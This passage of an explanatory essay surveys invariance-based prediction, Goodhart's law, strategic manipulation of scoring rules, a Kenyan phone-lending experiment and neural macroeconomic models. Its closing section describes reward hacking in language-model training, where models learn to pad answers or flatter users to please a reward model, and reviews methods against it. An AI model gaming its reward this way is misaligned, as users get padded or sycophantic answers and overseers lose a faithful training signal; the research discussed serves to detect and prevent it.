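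Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute part of ERM's success to using a larger pretrained network than some earlier studies, which suggests that better features in general matter more than a penalty for variation. *ERM++* (2023) supports this. It kept the ordinary objective but tuned the training length, starting point and parameter averaging, and it outperformed all the recent specialized methods on DomainBed. It also beat plain ERM by 15 percent on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, and matched methods that use large pretrained text encoders.

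IRM has done no better on tabular data about people. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on tasks such as predicting who receives food stamps, with US states among the domains. XGBoost, a standard method built from decision trees, averaged 77.0 percent accuracy in new domains, compared with 73.3 percent for an ordinary neural network and 64.9 percent for IRM. Each average covers five random settings of the method, so IRM's score partly reflects how much it depends on tuning.

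### Recovering the causes themselves

IRM is designed only to discard unreliable features. Causal representation learning is more ambitious. Schölkopf and colleagues define its aim as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations. For example, given video of a billiard table, a method should recover each ball's position and how the balls affect one another.

The central theoretical question is identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the hidden variables. Bing and colleagues write the observations as X = g(Z), where Z is the list of hidden variables and g is the unknown function that turns them into pixels. They count Z as identified if a method recovers each variable separately, though possibly in a different order or in different units. The method could give a ball's position in inches instead of centimetres, for example, but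 not just the sum of two balls' positions.

Invariance alone cannot recover the hidden causes. Suppose Y = Z1 + Z2 + noise, and let A = Z1 + Z2 and B = Z1 − Z2. In every environment, a model that represents each picture by A and B and predicts Y from A makes the same predictions as one that uses Z1 and Z2, so comparing their errors cannot distinguish them. Bing and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any invertible transformation of the hidden causes, because the last step of the predictor can undo it. Requiring the last step to be linear does not solve the problem either. If Y depends only on Z1, for instance, a model can distort Z2 in almost any way without affecting its predictions.

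Identifiability theorems therefore need more assumptions or richer data. Some restrict the function g, the causal relations among the hidden variables, or both. Others require data from interventions on the hidden variables, paired observations of what happened and what would have happened under an intervention, recordings over time, or knowledge of which variable each intervention changed.

A laboratory that can change one factor at a time may be able to meet such conditions, but ordinary photo collections seldom record what changed from one picture to the next. Success is also hard to check on real data because the true values of Z are usually unknown. Schölkopf and colleagues note that the right level of detail depends on the task, so there may be no single correct list of variables to recover.

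Scrambling the causes leaves the predictions unchanged, so a model can have the smallest possible worst-case error without representing any cause separately. Identifying the causes matters more to someone who wants to know what would happen if they changed one of them.

### Testing causal features directly

IRM may do poorly because it fails to find causal features, or because causal features are less useful than the theory suggests. In tabular data about people, the columns already have meanings, so researchers can pick out the causal features by hand and test how useful they are. Nastl and Hardt did this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

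For each task they drew up a short list of features that almost certainly affect the target and a longer list of "arguably causal" ones. For predicting diabetes across racial groups, for example, the short list included education, sex and past smoking. The longer one added obesity, diet and other features that may be both causes and effects of the disease. High blood pressure was on neither list, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

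In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature had the highest accuracy in both new and training domains, up to statistical error. Models given the longer list of causal features also did better than those given the shorter one. In new domains, accuracy fell at least as much for the causal models as for the models that used every feature, except in one task where the causal model had predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone. In the five tasks with clear effects of the target, adding those effects to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and four related methods never improved on standard models given the longer list, and invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it.

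These results are consistent with the worst-case theorem, which guarantees an advantage only under severe shifts. If two domains differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best predictor from all the features is the same in both, and leaving features out can only lose information. Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theorem's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, and that supporters of causal methods need to find real data sets where the methods succeed. They mention some candidates, including photographs of wild animals and predictions of hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

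In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that the study did not test stable causal mechanisms. In three tasks with some of the largest gaps between causal and all-feature models, they found that several of the supposedly causal features had the least stable relations to the target. Birthplace and race, for example, predicted income differently in different domains. Many non-causal features had nearly constant relations to the target. They argue that either the features were mislabeled or unmeasured variables disturbed the relations. In their own simulation, the all-feature model performed better when the non-causal relations stayed the same, and the causal model performed better when they changed sign.

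This reply defends the theorem but is little help to someone building a model. Nastl and Hardt chose their causes from published research and expert advice, as a careful practitioner would, and the resulting relations still changed between domains. Economists similarly found that parameters theory had led them to call deep could change.

### Hidden confounding

Reddy and colleagues use hidden confounding to explain why ERM performs well and why non-causal features are useful. They assume that an unmeasured variable U affects both the features and the target, and that its distribution differs between environments.

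Suppose all the patients in a hospital are equally ill, with a severity U that varies between hospitals. Doctors give each patient a dose X = U + noise, and recovery is Y = X − 2U. Within any hospital, an extra unit of the drug raises recovery by 1. But the average dose in a hospital is U and the average recovery is −U, so hospitals that give more of the drug have worse results, and a model trained on pooled data may estimate a negative effect for the drug. No prediction of Y from X alone is right in every hospital. Including each hospital's average dose as a second input solves the problem, since Y = X − 2 · (average dose). The same method works for Lucas's inflation example, where average inflation under each policy can serve as a proxy for expected inflation.

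In a simulation of this kind, Reddy and colleagues found that ordinary regression got the sign of the relation wrong and IRM behaved similarly. Supplying summary statistics for each environment recovered the right sign, and adding a non-causal feature that tracks U improved the predictions further. They conclude that a model should learn how the relation differs between environments instead of one relation that fits them all.

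Their evidence that hidden confounding explains the results on real data is weaker. They estimate how much information the environment adds about the target once the features are known, and get about 2 for most tasks. These estimates cannot be right, because a yes-or-no target carries at most one bit. They took their examples of possible confounders from a language model's suggestions. They report that XGBoost's accuracy in new domains rose from 69.9 percent with the short list of causal features to 77.0 percent with all features. That gain fits their account, but it would also occur if the extra features had stable correlations with the target, as Machlanski and colleagues propose.

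## Whether invariance survives optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is effort by a person or a program to raise a model's output. The tests so far did not involve it, because the differences among the hospitals and states were not attempts to change a model's predictions. A borrower who knows how a lender scores applicants does have a motive to change the inputs, and training a program to maximize a score has a similar effect. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law.

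A model built on invariant relations may seem to be an exception. The argument has four premises.

1. The model uses only causes of the target.
2. Whoever optimizes against the model can change those causes, but not the mechanism linking them to the target or the measurements that the model reads.
3. The mechanism still holds at the extreme values that optimization produces.
4. The target is what the model's user wants.

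If all four premises are true, the only way to raise the model's output is to raise something the user wants, but each premise can fail separately.

### Causes, effects and false records

In the earlier example, X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. Suppose X1 is training in programming, Y is skill, and X2 is the number of open-source contributions a person makes. An employer can predict skill from X1 alone, which is the causal model, or from the average of X1 and X2, which is more accurate as long as nobody interferes with X2. The table shows what happens when a job applicant tries to raise the prediction.

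| Action | Change in Y | Change in causal prediction | Change in two-variable prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise X1 by 4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Raise X2 by 4 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Falsify the record of X1 by 4 | 0 | +4 | +2 |

Padding X2 brings no reward under the causal model, as the argument predicts. But the causal model has no protection against a false record of X1, which distorts its predictions more than those of the two-variable model because the causal model puts all its weight on that record.

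Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference between gaming and improvement by treating people's responses to a model f as interventions. The improvement that f produces is

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y].

If I(f) is positive, the model encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming. In the table, only the first action is an improvement.

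Knowing whether a model uses causes is not enough to tell which of the two it encourages. Miller and colleagues show this with the same three-variable system and a model that uses only X2. Suppose that raising X2 by 2 takes an applicant 2 units of effort, but only 1 unit if the applicant also raises X1 by 1, because training makes it easier to contribute. If the effort needed for other changes is set suitably, the applicant's best response is to do both, which raises skill, Y, by 1 even though the model rewards only X2, an effect of skill.

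An employer who wants to encourage improvement therefore needs to know what people can change, how hard each change is, and how it affects the target. Past data may not be enough, because skill and open-source contributions could be correlated either because skilled people contribute more or because contributing builds skill. Miller and colleagues prove that any general procedure for designing models that encourage improvement could also be used to discover causal structure. For example, if the procedure were given a problem in which people can change only one feature, and it found a model that raised the target, that feature would have to be a cause of the target.

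A model that uses only causes can also fail if it gets the size of their effects wrong. Suppose unmeasured talent U raises skill too, so that Y = X1 + U, and each extra unit of training comes with an extra unit of talent on average. A regression of Y on X1 then has a slope of 2. An applicant who trains 4 units more raises the prediction by 8 but Y by only 4. An invariance test could miss this error, because the slope would be 2 in every environment with the same relationship between training and talent.

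Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, state the condition that rules this out. If a model uses only causes of the outcome, and the unmeasured causes are independent of the measured ones, people's responses change the distribution of the inputs but not the distribution of the outcome given those inputs. If the model uses only features correlated with the outcome, both change. People who started with different values of a feature may end up with the same value, so the model can no longer tell them apart.

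The premise about mechanisms and measurements is the hardest to defend, because people can often alter either. If employers reward weeks of training, some schools may sell weeks that teach less, which would weaken the effect of X1 on Y. Records are often easier to change than the facts they describe. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport ownership by 16 percent in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. They argue that restricting a model to structural predictors amounts to assuming that nobody can manipulate those predictors, however much effort or money they spend, whereas people can manipulate most behaviour with some effort or money.

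### Extreme values and the wrong target

Optimization tends to push inputs beyond the range of the data used to fit the model. Suppose the true mechanism is Y = X1 − 0.01·X1³ + noise, where X1 measures how much people train and the cubic term reflects that too much training wears them out. When X1 has variance 1, nearly all its values lie between −3 and 3, and a straight line with a slope of 0.97 fits well. At X1 = 10 the line predicts 9.7, but Y averages 0. Past about 5.8, more training lowers Y while the prediction keeps rising. An environment where X1 has variance 9 would give a slope of 0.73 and reveal the problem, but only because its data cover a wider range.

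The target may also be the wrong one. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, retell a possibly untrue story about a reward for dead cobras in colonial India. Some people bred cobras to kill them and collect the money. The number of dead cobras rose in the story, and a causal model of that number could have been perfectly accurate, but the authorities wanted fewer live cobras.

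Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart failures into four kinds, all of which can occur in the employer's problem.

| Kind of failure | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects errors that happen to be favourable | With X1 at variance 1, people with X2 = 6 have an average Y of only 4 |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a region where the old relation fails | At X1 = 10 the straight line predicts 9.7 and Y averages 0 |
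| Causal | The user's own action breaks the link between score and goal | The employer pays staff to make contributions, which raises X2 but not Y |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims breaks the link | An applicant falsifies the record of X1 |

Causal features help with causal failures and with adversarial failures that involve changing an effect of the target. They do not prevent the false record, which is a case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call "metric manipulation", in which someone sets the measure directly and changes nothing else. They also do not prevent regressional failure, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable with any imperfect measure. The model based on X1 is right on average about the people it selects, but it still passes over people whose skill comes from something other than training.

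### Modelling the response

Lucas's own remedy was to model how people respond to a policy instead of looking for a relation that the policy does not change. This also works for a predictive model if its designer knows how much it costs people to change their features. Suppose a feature has weight β in the model, and changing it by m costs a person (c/2)·m². The person gains β·m from the higher prediction, so the best choice is m = β/c, which raises the prediction by β²/c. In the two-variable model, X2 has weight 1/2. If c = 1/8 and people can change only X2, everyone raises X2 by 4 and the prediction by 2. The designer can then restore accuracy by subtracting 2 from every prediction.

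Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analyze this problem in general, with manipulation costs as the structural parameters. For each candidate set of weights, their algorithm computes how people facing those weights would change their features, applies the changes to the training data, and measures the error. It then picks the weights with the smallest error. They prove that the method is manipulation-proof when the costs are known. Standard cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out training data, does not detect the bias because nobody has manipulated the held-out data either.

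Subtracting a constant no longer works when people differ in their costs, because a high score may then reflect either the right qualities or a talent for gaming. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, allow for such differences. Their method chooses an intercept α and weights β to minimize

E[(y − α − β · (x + C⁻¹β))²],

where x is a person's natural behaviour, C is that person's matrix of manipulation costs, and C⁻¹β is the resulting change in behaviour. The method usually shrinks the weights of features that are easy to manipulate, but it can keep a feature that only the right people find easy to change.

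The usual alternative in industry is to keep the rule secret and retrain it as people learn to game it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case chosen to show how badly this approach can perform. Ordinary regression had a mean squared error of 0.25 on the training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining alternated between two kinds of rule, and the error was still above 1,000 after a thousand rounds. The rule designed to account for manipulation had an error of about 7.

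### The Kenya experiment

Björkegren and colleagues then tested the method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, where many lenders decide on small loans by analyzing how applicants use their phones. Manipulation is a problem for these lenders. One fraudster spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

The participants installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. In some weeks they received a fixed payment, so the app recorded their natural behaviour. In other weeks they received a random reward for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, and the researchers used their responses to estimate manipulation costs. The estimates imply that a reward of one cent per text would lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week, while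 one cent per outgoing call would lead to about two more calls.

In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned either an ordinary rule, fitted by LASSO, a standard regression method, or a robust rule designed to account for manipulation. They also randomized whether participants saw the formula. For income, the ordinary rule subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent, while the robust rule subtracted 0.11 cents. The weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to manipulate, fell only from 0.63 to 0.54 cents. The next table gives the root mean squared error, which measures the typical gap between what the rules paid and what they should have paid, across all the characteristics tested.

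| Condition | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to manipulate | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Incentive, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Incentive, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When participants saw the formula, the robust rule's error was 11 percent lower than the ordinary rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). Both errors were higher than the ordinary rule's error when its formula was hidden, by 23 percent for the ordinary rule and 9.3 percent for the robust one.

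The experiment is good evidence that modelling the response helps, but the model was rough. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the ordinary rule with its formula shown, far above the actual $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rule, $4.02, was close. The model also did not account for people responding less to penalties than to rewards. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income, so neither rule accurately identified who was rich.

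The robust rule depended on manipulation costs staying the same when the rule changed, not on causal features, since sending fewer texts does not make anyone richer. A cheap texting plan or a program that places calls automatically would change those costs, so calling them structural is a conjecture, as it is for the deep parameters of economics.

### Learned models under a new economic policy

Two recent projects test whether a neural network can predict the effects of a new economic policy, which is Lucas's original setting. Both used a simulated economy, so neither shows how well a network would perform with real households and firms.

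In *Can a Transformer "Learn" Economic Relationships?*, arpitrage and Imas trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on data from a New Keynesian model. In such a model, prices adjust slowly and people form expectations about policy. The two economists then tested the transformer with parameter values it had not seen. Its forecasts of output, inflation and interest rates almost matched the true values over 50 periods, while a linear model of the kind Lucas criticized had about ten times the forecasting error. When they simulated a single shock, such as a surprise change in policy, the transformer usually got the initial direction and rough size of the effect right, but its predictions swung up and down too much, sometimes changing sign.

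The comparison favoured the transformer, which received the economy's parameters and shocks as inputs. In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, whymacro objects that no real economist has this information, and that the test parameters came from the same distribution as the training parameters. When another researcher tried parameters further from the training data, the results got worse. After criticism, arpitrage and Imas trained a version that received only economic outcomes, and it beat a standard statistical filter. But whymacro notes that the filter had only one history to learn from, and thinks neither exercise shows much about what happens after the economy's rules change.

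In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) built a larger test called DSGE-Gym. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models are the structural models that many macroeconomists adopted after Lucas. Xu used eight of them to simulate economies, trained networks on data from one policy, and measured how well they predicted the next period under another. Xu then trained the same networks on an equal amount of simulated data covering many policies and rarer shocks. The results below are for a transformer in six of the economies, and an error of 1 is roughly one standard deviation of a variable's normal movement.

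| Simulated economy | Policy change | Error, trained on one policy | Error, trained on many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic economy without money | Higher, more persistent public spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Economy with job search | Higher unemployment benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Economy with new firms entering | Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| New Keynesian economy | Interest rates respond more to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
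| Two-country economy | Interest rates also respond to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| European Central Bank model | Euro-area rates respond more to inflation | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Xu summarizes the large gains from broader training as 10- to 280-fold reductions in error across network types. These gains occurred only where the new policy moved the economy out of its usual range. In the last three economies, the policy kept variables close to familiar values, so the networks' errors were already small, and broader training helped little or did harm.

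The large gains do not show that networks can generalize to new policies because, as Xu says, the test policies lay within the range covered by the broader training data. Xu also did not compare the structural data with equally varied data from a non-structural source, so the benefit may have come from variety alone. The broader training is in effect Lucas's remedy, because the data came from a structural model that already accounted for how people would respond to each policy. If that model were wrong about real people, the network would learn its errors, and Estrella and Fuhrer's tests on US data give some reason to expect errors.

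### Reward models that ignore length

Training language models puts predictive models under especially strong pressure. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tended to prefer longer answers, the language model may learn to pad its answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

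Several methods try to make reward models ignore such features, but some earlier ones require the designer to name the harmful feature. ODIN, for example, splits the reward into one part for length and another for quality.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which requires a list of good features instead. A language model lists the features that matter for an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one of these features. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also learns to score two answers as a tie when they are paired with an unrelated question, because neither is useful. Crome thus assumes that true quality depends only on the listed features, and treats everything else, including length and formatting, as spurious.

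Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4 percent. Srivastava and colleagues also tested it under optimization pressure by having a language model write N answers and using the reward model to select the best. Crome selected better answers than competing reward models, and its advantage persisted as N grew. This pressure is fairly mild, since the reward model only selects among answers that the language model would have written anyway.

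In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put their method, CausalRM, under stronger pressure by training language models against it with reinforcement learning. On mathematics and dialogue, the resulting models outperformed those trained against competing reward models. CausalRM was also less sensitive to length and sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user), both of which Yang and colleagues assume are irrelevant to quality.

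CausalRM splits its internal representation of an answer into two parts without requiring a list of good or bad features. It predicts the reward from the first part and trains the second to contain no information about the reward. But this procedure alone cannot identify causes. If length predicts people's choices throughout the training data, the procedure removes length from the second part and may leave it in the first. Any protection then comes from a further penalty on how much information the first part holds, which may remove weak signals but cannot distinguish a spurious signal from a causal one.

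Length may also be a real cause of the target. A reward model's target is people's choices, and if longer answers impress people, length affects those choices. A model that used all the causes of the target, and only those, would then still reward padding. Removing length means judging that people are wrong to be impressed by it, which will sometimes be a mistake, as when a proof is longer because it is complete.
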